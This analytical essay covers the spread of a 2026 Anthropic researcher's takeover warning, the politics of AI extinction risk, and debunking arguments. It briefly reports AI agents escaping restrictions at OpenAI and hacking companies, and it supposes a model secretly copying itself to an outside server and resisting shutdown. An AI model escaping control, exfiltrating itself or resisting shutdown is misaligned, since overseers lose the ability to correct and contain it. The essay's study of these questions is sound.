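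Lichtenberg's favored explanation is opposition to data centers. He cites tracking by Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup, which found that Americans were evenly split among support, opposition and indecision until a majority turned against data centers in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about higher electricity prices. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. These figures come from the same AI-assisted article, and the surveys asked different questions, so they are better evidence of a trend than of its exact size.

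The explanation closest to the sociological account is that opposition to data centers prepared people for the warning. Residents who can't stop a company from building a huge data center next to their town have a concrete reason to feel powerless over AI, and Coxon's description of reckless companies would match what they had seen. But someone can oppose a data center because of the electricity bill without thinking about human extinction. If the explanation is right, people living near a disputed site should have shared the warning more than similar people elsewhere, but nobody seems to have checked whether they did.

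Paddo, a technology blogger, credits Coxon's colleagues instead. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, who also work there, supported his account. Paddo says that when researchers resigned in the past, their former colleagues mostly stayed silent.

Their support was unusually persuasive because Coxon had claimed that people at Anthropic believe AI might kill everyone. Hubinger can confirm that they believe this, though nobody can confirm that AI will kill everyone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the result a preference cascade, in which people who have kept an opinion to themselves reveal it once others do. Carla did nearly the opposite when she hid her own evidence to follow the group. Still, colleagues share much of the same evidence and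 many of the same assumptions, and Lambert thinks the atmosphere at AI companies distorts their employees' judgment. Agreement among several colleagues is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among several independent experts.

The timing makes it hard to tell how much this support helped the thread spread. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, had already reported Hubinger's reply by the morning after the thread appeared. The reply may have made the thread spread, but the thread's success may also have prompted Hubinger and others to reply. Data on how fast people were sharing the thread just before and after he posted would help to separate these effects.

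Coxon's claim to have no financial stake in Anthropic probably also made him more believable, because people often suspect that warnings about AI are advertising. He told Axios that he had left before any of his shares vested and so had nothing to gain from making the company look powerful. But his short time there, which reports put at anywhere from six weeks to four months, counted against him.

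Other writers point to the events of that summer. In a look back at the year since *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was published, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write that AI agents began to break out of their restrictions inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. They add that OpenAI disclosed part of this at the end of July, and that the public learned in August that the attack on Hugging Face had been worse than the first announcements implied. Lambert compares the public to damp ground on which people had been striking matches for years, and says the incidents and the breakthroughs in AI's abilities dried it out.

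The incidents and the growth in AI's abilities are connected explanations, because a system has to be good at hacking before it can hack a company. The data centers are connected too, since companies build them to train and run more capable AI. All three grew between Sharma's resignation and Coxon's, so we can't tell which mattered most by comparing those two episodes.

The July letter received far less attention than Coxon did, even though its signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. When it appeared, most Americans already opposed data centers and news of the incidents was breaking. So neither opposition to data centers nor the support of well-placed insiders was enough on its own. Perhaps the further revelations of August made the difference, or perhaps people find a request for government support less interesting than a young man quitting his job because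 he thinks everyone might die.

The earlier resignations also differed in wording from Coxon's more than Lichtenberg and paddo suggest. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a criticism of one company's priorities. Sharma wrote that the world was in peril, but Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* notes that he blamed a series of crises, not only AI. His letter had footnotes and ended with a poem, and PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* made fun of it. Such mockery attenuates a warning because it gives readers a reason to share the joke instead. If the earlier messages had been as blunt as Coxon's, they might have spread further even in a calmer year.

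Luck may also account for a good part of the difference. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment in which more than 14,000 people could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants could see how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers divided these participants into eight groups, each with its own download counts starting from zero. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but most could finish almost anywhere in the rankings. One song came first in one group and fortieth in another.

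Whether a warning spreads probably depends on luck, especially at the start, when a few people's decisions matter a lot. If each sharer shows a warning to 20 people and each of them has a 6% chance of passing it on, the warning will usually keep growing once thousands are sharing it. But if it starts with one person, it has about a two in three chance of dying out.

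## How the takeover story enters politics

Some politicians took up the takeover story in 2023, three years before Jacob Coxon resigned. Researchers and executives warned of extinction that year, and by the end of it their warning had reached the European Parliament and helped bring 28 countries to a summit in England. In 2026, two months before an election, politicians were also responding to alarmed voters. Only this response to voters began with how ordinary people feel, so only it can support the sociological account.

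### From two letters to a summit

In 2018 a committee of the House of Lords considered the possibility of machines more intelligent than people and concluded that AI's real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane". *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, shows that ministers took much the same view in March 2023, when they thought it "premature" to write rules for the kind of model behind ChatGPT.

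The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter that month, and the Conservative MP Damian Collins cited it in Parliament to argue that companies should have to show their systems are safe. On May 24 the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They discussed existential risk and suggested that Britain could lead an international summit. On May 30 the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction, which all three had signed. Because the meeting came first, private access to Sunak may have mattered more than the public warning.

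In June Sunak announced the summit. He also refocused a £100 million government taskforce on safety and appointed Ian Hogarth to lead it. Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, had signed the pause letter.

In September the president of the European Commission read the whole extinction statement to the European Parliament in her *2023 State of the Union Address* (von der Leyen, 2023). She then proposed finishing the AI Act, which the Commission had put forward two years before the letters, and creating a global panel of scientists to study AI, like the one that studies the climate. She also offered AI start-ups the use of Europe's supercomputers to train their models, which would speed up AI development. The warning mostly added urgency to a program she already had.

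The summit took place that November at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed a joint text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The text uses the word "catastrophic" once, "issues of control" twice and "inclusive" six times, and does not mention "extinction". UK ministers were a little blunter in a statement to Parliament, where they listed "loss of control" among the potential harms that attendees had found particularly pressing.

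Some campaigners had set their standards for the Bletchley summit in advance. *Taking control* (2023) defined a summit as "adequate" if its members acknowledged the extinction risk and agreed in principle to limit the growth of AI models, and "insufficient" if it produced voluntary measures that ignored extinction. Bletchley failed by that standard, but other sympathetic readers had expected less. One commenter on a forum post from the time, *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, noted that the declaration avoided mentioning takeover but still gave its wording about a B+.

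Britain also set up the world's first government institute for testing advanced AI, but Sunak said the country would not "rush to regulate". Labour promised binding rules before it won the 2024 election but had not introduced them a year later. The European Union went further because it was already negotiating a bill. Its lawmakers added duties for companies whose models need more than 10^25 calculations to train. Bareis and colleagues point out that in 2024 Yoshua Bengio became chair of one of the groups drafting the code of practice for these companies.

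### A bill in California

Experts came closest to getting a law of their own in California, where State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which the Center for AI Safety had helped to draft. According to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024), the bill was meant to prevent "critical harms" such as cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction, and would have made developers liable for them. Developers would also have needed a way to shut a model down completely. That requirement comes directly from the takeover story, although people could cause most of the harms the bill named.

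California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. OpenAI and much of Silicon Valley opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In his veto message, which Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* quotes, he used the language of control to argue against the bill. He wrote that by covering only the largest models, it could give people "a false sense of security about controlling this fast-moving technology".

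The subject had received little attention in Washington. Senator Chuck Schumer published a plan for AI legislation in May 2024, after months of briefings with executives, experts and civil society groups. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) found one mention of existential risk in the plan and its accompanying material.

The experts had money but lacked a large number of voters who cared. The Future of Life Institute alone received over $600 million for work on the subject, according to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical critique of the idea that AI systems would seek power.

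### Problems, proposals and political moments

The American political scientist John Kingdon explained in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) why governments act on an issue in one year after ignoring it for ten. He described three streams that mostly run separately:

- Problems get attention when something dramatic happens or a statistic changes.
- Policies are proposals that specialists work out and often keep for years.
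- Politics includes elections, the public mood and pressure from organized groups.

A big change becomes possible when the three come together, an opening Kingdon called a policy window. It usually closes quickly, so it favors those who have a proposal ready and can attach it to whatever people are worried about.

The Bletchley summit is a good example. The same Lords committee that found AI's risks mundane in 2018 had suggested holding a global summit in London by the end of 2019 on the ethical use of AI, but nobody organized it. The proposal returned in 2023 to address a different problem, when Sunak was looking for a role for Britain after Brexit.

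| | Bletchley summit, 2023 | SB 1047, 2024 | White House accord, September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problem | ChatGPT and the extinction statement | Harm from models that did not exist yet | AI agents hacking companies, and Coxon's warning |
| Proposal on hand | A summit, suggested in 2018 | Safety tests and liability | Voluntary commitments, as in 2023 and 2024 |
| Political moment | A new prime minister seeking a global role | Strong opposition from companies, little public pressure | Midterm elections five weeks away and a worried public |
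| Result | Joint declaration | Veto | Companies signed |

The bottom rows show why it matters how much voters think about an issue. A leader can hold a summit on something voters rarely mention because doing so makes few enemies. But a governor who signs a law exposing rich companies to lawsuits makes powerful enemies, and wants to know that voters will notice.

Kingdon's theory has the same weakness as resonance, because anyone who already knows the outcome can find three streams that explain it. A prediction would be more convincing, and Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* contains one. It looks ahead to all of 2026 and advises people who want AI legislation to prepare for the period just after the midterms, before the next primaries close the window. If Congress passes a serious AI law in 2027, that will count in the theory's favor.

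### When a story becomes a threshold

Kingdon's theory covers when governments act, while Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology at Harvard, is more interested in what they think they are acting on. She uses the term sociotechnical imaginaries for "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people expect science and technology to bring about. An imaginary lasts even when attention moves on because officials have built it into budgets, agencies and rules.

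In *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), Oldenburg and Papyshev compare three manifestos about AI. One is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligent AI to wipe out humanity. Another is by the investor Marc Andreessen, who expects technology to solve every material problem if governments leave it alone. The third is by the Distributed AI Research Institute, whose members care about the harm AI does to marginalized people now. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three treat the future as nearly fixed unless the world adopts the writer's remedy. For the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that remedy is an international "off switch".

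They then look for traces of these visions in policy. The clearest is in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required companies to report any training run that used more than 10^26 calculations. The reasoning is that if the danger comes from a system more capable than people, and capability comes from computing power, the government should watch the largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's legislators used the same figure later that year to decide which models their new AI law would cover, which is roughly what Jasanoff means by "institutionally stabilized".

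However, a computing threshold is weak evidence that officials believe in a takeover. They might also support one because they worry about chemical weapons or want to spare small companies the paperwork. Oldenburg and Papyshev admit that they don't know how these ideas reach policymakers, and they analyzed only one text from each camp. The three executives' meeting with Sunak is one documented channel.

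Bareis and colleagues count Andreessen's closeness to Vice President JD Vance among the ways the extinction agenda reached the center of American policy. That seems wrong, because in his manifesto Andreessen mocks people who worry about such things, and Oldenburg and Papyshev reasonably treat him as the agenda's opponent.

### Counting who talks about extinction

If the takeover story had entered politics widely before 2026, we would expect politicians to have talked about it. There are some partial counts of references to extinction or loss of control, but nobody seems to have published a full count across the records of a parliament or of Congress.

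*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examines 74 opinion pieces about AI published in leading Swedish newspapers between 2000 and October 2023. Three researchers classified each piece as mainly about a near-term risk, a long-term or existential risk, or no risk. Eleven were mainly about long-term or existential risk. Academics wrote eight of these, and people working in industry, or in both industry and academia, wrote the other three. Politicians wrote 14 of the 74 pieces, none of them mainly about long-term or existential risk.

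Among the academics, one mathematician wrote four of the pieces about long-term risk, and computer scientists wrote none. In Sweden, at least, the experts who brought the takeover story into politics were a handful of people, most of them from outside the field.

The order of the steps in the sociological account depends on whether politicians lead public opinion or follow it. Bruinsma and colleagues cite older research in which Swedish voters took their views on computers and robots from the political parties, whereas American legislators tend to follow the public. One might therefore expect politicians to lead opinion on AI in Europe and to follow it in the United States. Von der Leyen's speech fits the expectation for Europe. But there is little sign that politicians' attention to AI in 2023 made people more afraid. In Pew's American surveys, at least, general concern about AI stopped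 growing that year.

The best count of how many members of Congress take artificial general intelligence (AGI) seriously comes from *What Washington says about AGI*, a blog post from before September 2026. AGI means AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task. The blogger used one AI model to collect every member's public statements and another to score them. By that count, only about 20 of the 535 members took AGI seriously, and 151 had said nothing substantial about AI.

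The post profiles 21 members. Of the 11 on the Democratic side, including the independent Bernie Sanders, 10 were at least somewhat concerned about safety. At most four of the 10 Republicans were, and the other six worried mainly that China would build AGI first. The AI-generated scores are noisy, as the post notes, and the groups are small, but the gap is wide. It is much wider than the gap between the two parties' voters, who differed by only ten points in September on whether AI might destroy humanity.

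Individual quotations can make the story seem more common in Washington than it was. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) contains striking examples about loss of control and "the end of humanity". One is from Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia who was in his seventies and studying for a degree in machine learning, which few of his colleagues were doing.

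Word counts will also be harder to interpret. On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). A search of government documents for that phrase in 2027 will return references to routine software along with references to machines that might take over the world.

### Two days in September

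Coxon posted his warning on a Tuesday. By Wednesday afternoon, Axios reported, Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Representative Ted Lieu renewed his call for an AI kill switch, and Beyer hoped the warning would help his colleagues see the need for regulation. Sanders was arranging a briefing for senators. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican known for wanting to beat China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said the industry needed guardrails. In Britain, Lichtenberg adds, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models.

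Few of these politicians were converts, though their range is impressive. Sanders, Murphy, Lieu and Beyer are among the 21 members in the earlier count, and Coxon's warning gave them a much larger audience for what they already believed. Only Cruz's words suggest a real change, and supporting guardrails commits him to very little.

Some proposals were also much stricter than others. According to Semafor, a bipartisan bill was gaining support behind the scenes in the Senate while progressives demanded more. Representative Ro Khanna wanted the government to certify new models and to be able to bring criminal charges against companies. Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and pause AI development.

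Congress faced pressure from others besides voters. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* attributes much of Congress's focus on AI to systems that had carried out cyberattacks by themselves. It also cites a report that OpenAI contacted congressional offices on September 9, the day after Coxon's thread, to urge them to act.

Some of the pressure from voters was organized as well. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, says it has helped people send over 195,000 messages to their elected officials and has given more than 100 briefings to members of Congress and their staff. If each supporter wrote to two senators and a representative, the messages came from about 65,000 people, or one American adult in 4,000. A congressional office would notice that many messages, but they are weak evidence of what other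 Americans think.

### Who has taken control

Politicians who use the takeover story usually cast a real person or group as the villain, because it is hard to campaign against an AI system that doesn't exist yet.

On the left, politicians who tell the takeover story blame the companies. Common Dreams quotes Sanders's response to Coxon, in which he stressed that the people building AI admit it could threaten humanity. He and Representative Greg Casar later proposed an Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act, which would outlaw systems that humanity cannot fully control. Its sponsors argue that the future must not be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". Their story combines two claims about losing control, that the public has already lost its say to the companies and that the companies are about to lose control of the machines.

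Others on the left want the story to have only the companies, not the machines, as villains. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and salvation encourages people to overlook data centers and AI weapons while technology executives grow rich.

On the right, the people in control are more often described as elites with plans for everyone else. The Republican senator Josh Hawley, one of the few in his party who worried about AI safety early on, has said that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist". He traces the danger to the aims of transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of human nature.

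People can direct the same suspicion at the warning itself. The New American is a magazine of the John Birch Society, which has warned since the Cold War of plots to create a world government. The day after Coxon's thread, *The "Rogue AI" Scare* (Kyrylenko, 2026) raised the possibility of a "new globalist push". Five days later, *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm or a Scheme for Control?* (Dragu, 2026) asked in its summary whether the talk of extinction is an excuse for global control.

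Strom (2026) argues in *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped* that AI companies want regulation so that they can form a cartel and escape financial ruin, and that in return Democrats will get to decide what AI tells people about the world. He calls this "the COVID playbook", in which frightened people accept measures they would normally refuse. He thinks Skynet is just the danger that is easiest to sell, and the first real danger on his own list is "totalitarian information control".

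Strom is as worried about losing control as Sanders is, and he distrusts the same companies. But the usual proposal for preventing an AI takeover is a powerful regulator or an international treaty. Either one looks like a further loss of control to someone who already feels that distant institutions run his life.

This complicates the test of the account. Suppose a case for AI takeover raises belief by 10 points among people who feel in control and by 20 points among people who feel powerless and blame companies. Suppose it has no effect on people who feel just as powerless but blame governments and global elites, because they take it for a trick. If the two powerless groups are equally large, their average increase is also 10 points, and b3, the extra effect of the story on powerless people, comes out as zero. Researchers would conclude that powerlessness makes no difference, when it raised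 the effect by 10 points in one group and lowered it by 10 points in the other. They would need to ask people whom they blame as well as how powerless they feel.

People who dismiss the warning as a scheme are probably a minority even on the right. Most Trump voters in September's Politico poll saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity. Conservative writers also have simpler reasons for doubt, which a reader can accept without feeling powerless. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria. Everyone else loses* questions how an entry-level employee could become a whistleblower within five months. The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* treats the warning as a repeat of climate alarm.

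### The midterm elections

AI was a campaign issue long before Coxon resigned. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reported a year ahead that Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, was running for Congress, as was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had also championed AI safety. Transformer's *The AI midterm races to watch* reported that by the start of 2026 the industry was backing Leading the Future, a $100 million campaign group.

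Candidates had also learned which AI issues were useful to them. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* notes that Abigail Spanberger won the 2025 Virginia governor's race after promising to make data centers pay their share of electricity costs. An analyst quoted in the article was still waiting for a politician to do for AI what Trump had done for trade. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* describes the popular debate of 2025 as humans against machines, but its examples are lost jobs and customer-service bots.

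September's alarm does not seem to have replaced these issues. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. This fits the results of the 2025 message tests, in which messages about jobs and children did best and those about extinction did worst.

After the Democrats won both houses of Congress, Transformer wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But it found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly, groups favoring AI safety did well, and strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

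These findings are compatible. Legislators can worry that AI might decide the next election without proof that it decided an earlier one, and campaign spending is less frightening when it fails to defeat the candidates it targets. But the campaign groups' results are only rough evidence, because the groups choose which races to enter, and any group that mostly backed Democrats would have looked successful in a year when Democrats won by wide margins.

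### What public fear can explain

Governors signed the main state laws before the alarm over Coxon's warning in September 2026, so the alarm can't have caused them.

| Outcome | Date | Could September's alarm have caused it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | No |
| White House accord | September 29, 2026 | Possibly, along with the hacking incidents and lobbying by companies |
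| Trump's AI task force | October 4, 2026 | Possibly, for the same reasons |
| Trump's acceptance of guardrails | Early November 2026 | Possibly, and the election may also have mattered |

The older, steadier unease about AI may have helped the state laws pass. But it was about as common when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 as when he signed SB 53 exactly a year later. The bill had changed more than public opinion. SB 53 dropped its predecessor's broad liability and mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. This fits Kingdon's account of how specialists rework a failed proposal until it has fewer opponents.

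New York followed with similar duties, which take effect in January 2027. Illinois went furthest, with a law that Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. Governor JB Pritzker signed it even though Trump had issued an executive order against state AI laws.

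Trump's own change of tone is more likely to be an effect of public fear. On September 14 he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On September 29 he and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", according to Reuters, as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. But the change was limited, and on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

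He may have been responding to polls in which a majority of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. But by then the hacking incidents had also alarmed officials, and the companies themselves were asking for rules. Without an account from inside the White House, we can't tell which of these persuaded him.

Public fear may well have determined when the president acted, but the terms of the accord suggest that it had much less influence on what he agreed to. In a September Quinnipiac poll, most Americans said they wanted AI companies to slow down or stop. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies agreed under the accord to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Neither measure requires anyone to slow down. Both resemble measures that AI policy specialists had proposed for years and that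 Illinois had partly written into law that summer.

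## Does explaining the audience discredit the warning?

If researchers ran the missing experiment and found that a warning of AI takeover persuades powerless people much more than it persuades everyone else, many readers would take this as a reason to stop worrying. If people would believe in a takeover whether or not one was coming, their belief is not evidence that one is coming.

Philosophers call this a debunking argument. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane, 2011) explains that it needs two premises: that a person's belief has a particular cause, and that this cause is "off track", meaning that it has no connection with whether the belief is true. For example, someone who tosses a coin to decide whether a mushroom is poisonous has no good reason to believe the answer, even if it happens to be correct.

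For AI, the argument would be that people believe in a takeover because they feel they have no control over technology, and would feel this way even if every AI system were perfectly obedient.

### How much public belief is worth

To see how far explaining people's belief can discredit the warning, imagine 1,000 possible worlds, in 100 of which AI is about to escape control. People believe in a takeover in 80% of the dangerous worlds, but also in 70% of the safe ones, because they feel powerless in both.

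| | Danger is real | Danger is not real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief is widespread | 80 | 630 |
| Belief is not widespread | 20 | 270 |

Before looking at public opinion, we should put the probability of danger at 10%. Learning that belief is widespread narrows the possibilities to 710 worlds, 80 of which are dangerous. The probability therefore rises only slightly, to 80/710, or about 11.3%.

If only 20% of the safe worlds had widespread belief, the same discovery would raise the probability to about 31%. Someone who thought the public was that well informed, and then learned how much powerlessness affects belief, should lower their estimate from 31% to 11%. But the explanation doesn't justify going below 10%, because that figure didn't depend on public opinion.

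Other evidence still counts in full. Suppose a laboratory discovers that one of its models has secretly copied itself to an outside server, and that such a discovery is three times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one. The probability of danger then rises from 11.3% to about 28%, however the public feels about technology. The same applies to evidence against the danger. Quanta Magazine suggests that scary stories about AI reveal more about us than about language models. That suggestion doesn't damage Harari's story about GPT-4 and the puzzle, but the magazine writer's comparison of the story with the transcripts of the experiment does.

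Kahane stresses that a debunking argument can't show that a belief is false. He also considers its causal premise very ambitious. He gives the example of speculation that Karl Marx's theory of alienation came from a painful skin disease that causes self-loathing. Even if the disease influenced Marx, it may only have drawn his attention to something he had other reasons to believe.

The weak version of the sociological account gives powerlessness the same role. Only the strong version, in which few people would believe the warning without feeling powerless, would undermine their belief, and it has the least evidence behind it. A woman who first listened to Jacob Coxon because she was angry about a data center may since have read the arguments and found them convincing, though she may also have read them hoping to be convinced.

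### Explaining calm as well as fear

In the 1970s the Edinburgh sociologist David Bloor proposed four rules for studying scientific beliefs, which Kusch quotes in *Scientific Realism and Social Epistemology*. Sociologists should look for the causes of beliefs, study both true and false ones, explain both with the same types of cause, and be willing to apply these rules to sociology itself. The third rule is known as the symmetry principle.

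Kusch's example is Steven Shapin's study of phrenology, the theory that the shape of a person's skull reveals their character. Phrenology appealed to a rising middle class in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh. Phrenologists divided the mind into about 30 separate faculties, which made a society with many specialized professions seem natural. They were wrong about skulls but recognized that the brain's grey and white matter have different functions. The same social interests help explain why people accepted both, so we can't tell the mistakes from the discovery by pointing out those interests.

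Critics accused Bloor of treating all beliefs as equally valid. In *Interview with David Bloor* (Briatte, 2007), he replied that he wanted sociologists to be equally curious about true and false beliefs.

A better objection, which Kusch takes from the philosopher Nick Tosh, is that a fact can help cause a true belief, but a nonexistent fact can't cause a false one. Another philosopher, Tim Lewens, imagines that Bigfoot is hiding in a cave. Jim goes in and sees it, while John sleeps outside. Any good explanation of why only Jim believes in Bigfoot has to include Bigfoot. Likewise, if AI agents did hack companies in the summer of 2026, an explanation of that autumn's fear has to include the hacking as well as people's feelings.

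The principle is still a useful check on anyone who explains only the views of people they disagree with. Someone who attributes fear of AI to powerlessness should also ask why other people are calm.

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) argues that people whose careers, funding and stock options depend on AI will find it hard to accept that it may be unsafe. He also suggests that people underestimate their own risk of harm, and that some reject the idea of superintelligence because it would make them feel useless. People with secure positions and confidence in the authorities also tend to see less danger in technology, and people who feel in charge of their lives tend to neglect AI's dangers.

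None of these causes has much to do with whether AI will escape control, so they make calm weaker evidence, just as powerlessness makes fear weaker evidence. If neither side's feelings depend much on the actual risk, we can learn little about that risk by counting how many people are frightened or calm.

Yampolskiy could have been more even-handed with his material. He compares skeptics to people who deny climate change, and treats agreement among AI safety researchers as a scientific consensus. But people who think AI is safe are unlikely to choose a career in making it safer, so one would expect safety researchers to agree there is a problem. Some of them also depend on donors who share their worries, which gives them a financial interest in raising alarm.

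### What the journals leave out

The more serious criticism is that the scholars who defend the warning have no good arguments for it. If that is true, the public can't have learned good arguments from them.

Bareis and colleagues offer the most systematic evidence for this. Their database search found 233 records, which they reduced to 81 papers by removing duplicates and papers that weren't mainly about existential risk from AI. At least two of the three researchers read each paper.

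Bareis and colleagues object especially to precise numbers with little evidence behind them. One paper suggests that AI agents built on language models could reduce the probability of an existential catastrophe to about 0.05%. Another argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make an author look like an expert who has measured something, and pressure readers to act.

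Many papers also assume that AI will become conscious or develop a will of its own, without explaining how. They say almost nothing about infrastructure, and only one explicitly examines the interests and power of the big technology companies. Yet these companies own social media platforms and chatbots, so they have unusual influence over what people hear about AI, including its dangers. Bareis and colleagues conclude that the futures in these papers are "wishful worries", meaning problems that would be nice to have compared with the real ones. They also conclude that policymakers should not prioritize these worries.

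The criticism of the numbers seems right, but the one about consciousness misses the main argument that AI could take over. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) traces the danger to the difficulty of specifying exactly what we want, as King Midas found when his food turned to gold. The rest of the argument is that a very capable system would resist being switched off in order to reach its goal. That may be wrong, but it doesn't require the system to feel anything.

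The neglect of companies and infrastructure is a real gap, but filling it could make the danger look larger or smaller. An AI system that needs enormous data centers and chips from a few factories should be easier to shut down, but a company racing its competitors might keep a system running after seeing signs of trouble. Bareis and colleagues also cite a paper in which the philosopher David Thorstad argued that slower progress in hardware and research would limit AI's growth. AI has improved so quickly since their 2024 search that this objection now looks weaker.

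Even a perfect review of the journals could show only that scholars had failed to make the case for AI catastrophe in them. That would be a good reason to ignore their percentage estimates of the risk, but it would not show that AI is safe.

Bloor's rules apply to the reviewers too. Scholars who study technology and power for a living may be inclined to think that a debate needs more attention to both. We would have to check the papers to find out whether they are right, because that inclination doesn't make them wrong.

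### Earlier warnings that came to nothing

Some skeptics see the fear of AI as a moral panic. They think AI is the latest thing onto which an anxious society has projected its troubles. The sociologist Stanley Cohen made the term "moral panic" famous in 1972 with a study of how British newspapers portrayed minor fights between young people in seaside towns as a national menace.

James Lewis's CSIS commentary, for example, lists predictions of famine, overpopulation and the end of oil that proved wrong. Lewis attributes the fear of AI partly to the memory of nuclear war, and partly to a loss of faith that democratic societies can manage change, after failures such as the 2008 financial crisis and the wars in the Middle East. This explanation is close to the sociological account, except that he starts from the conclusion that the warnings are false. He writes, "The question is not whether they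 are right, since they are not," and asks only why people make them.

A record of false alarms is some evidence against a new one, and a careful skeptic could cite it without explaining why people believe such warnings. If people had predicted human extinction from 20 different causes and been wrong each time, the next prediction would have a 1 in 22 chance of being right, or about 4.5%, under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. That is much lower than many AI researchers fear, but far higher than the risk of death people accept when they board a plane.

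The record of past predictions is also biased, because nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of extinction. And people sometimes prevent the disasters they predict, which makes a good warning look mistaken afterward.

Some of Lewis's examples do not support him. He mocks a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, because Covid killed 7 million people over three years. That figure counts only confirmed deaths. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, and some other estimates are higher. The warning came shortly before the worst pandemic in a century, so it is a poor example of an imaginary catastrophe. Lewis also accepts that a nuclear war could have been an existential catastrophe.

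Cohen said that calling something a moral panic doesn't imply the problem is imaginary, only that people have exaggerated it. To know whether people exaggerate the danger of AI, we first need to estimate it.

### A story that suits the companies

Ball and Lennard are suspicious of the people telling the story. Ball argues that the industry has taught the public to see its leaders as geniuses whose inventions are beyond ordinary understanding. To people who accept this, a warning that the technology could kill everyone sounds like more proof of its makers' brilliance. He describes a BBC interviewer who heard Geoffrey Hinton call a 10% risk of extinction "not unreasonable" and could only answer "Wow. Oh my god."

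Ball thinks the companies have come to believe their own myth, so he doesn't need to accuse anyone of lying, which makes his criticism stronger. Outsiders can't examine the most capable models, so they depend on people who chose to work at AI companies, many of whom already expected AI to become extremely powerful.

Lennard points out that executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, just as people of all political views were turning against data centers and New York was banning AI in classrooms. She calls talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way" to avoid discussing the harm AI already does.

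A convenient warning can still be true. A company that sells burglar alarms benefits when people fear burglars, but burglars exist. What the company's interest changes is how much its word is worth, and another invented example can show by how much. Suppose again that we start with a 10% probability that AI is dangerous, and then hear an executive speak:

| What we hear | Chance of hearing it if AI is dangerous | Chance of hearing it if AI is safe | Probability of danger afterward |
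| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reassurance, when only reassurance is profitable | 90% | 95% | 9.5% |
| A warning, when only reassurance is profitable | 10% | 5% | 18.2% |
| A warning, when warnings are profitable too | 55% | 50% | 10.9% |

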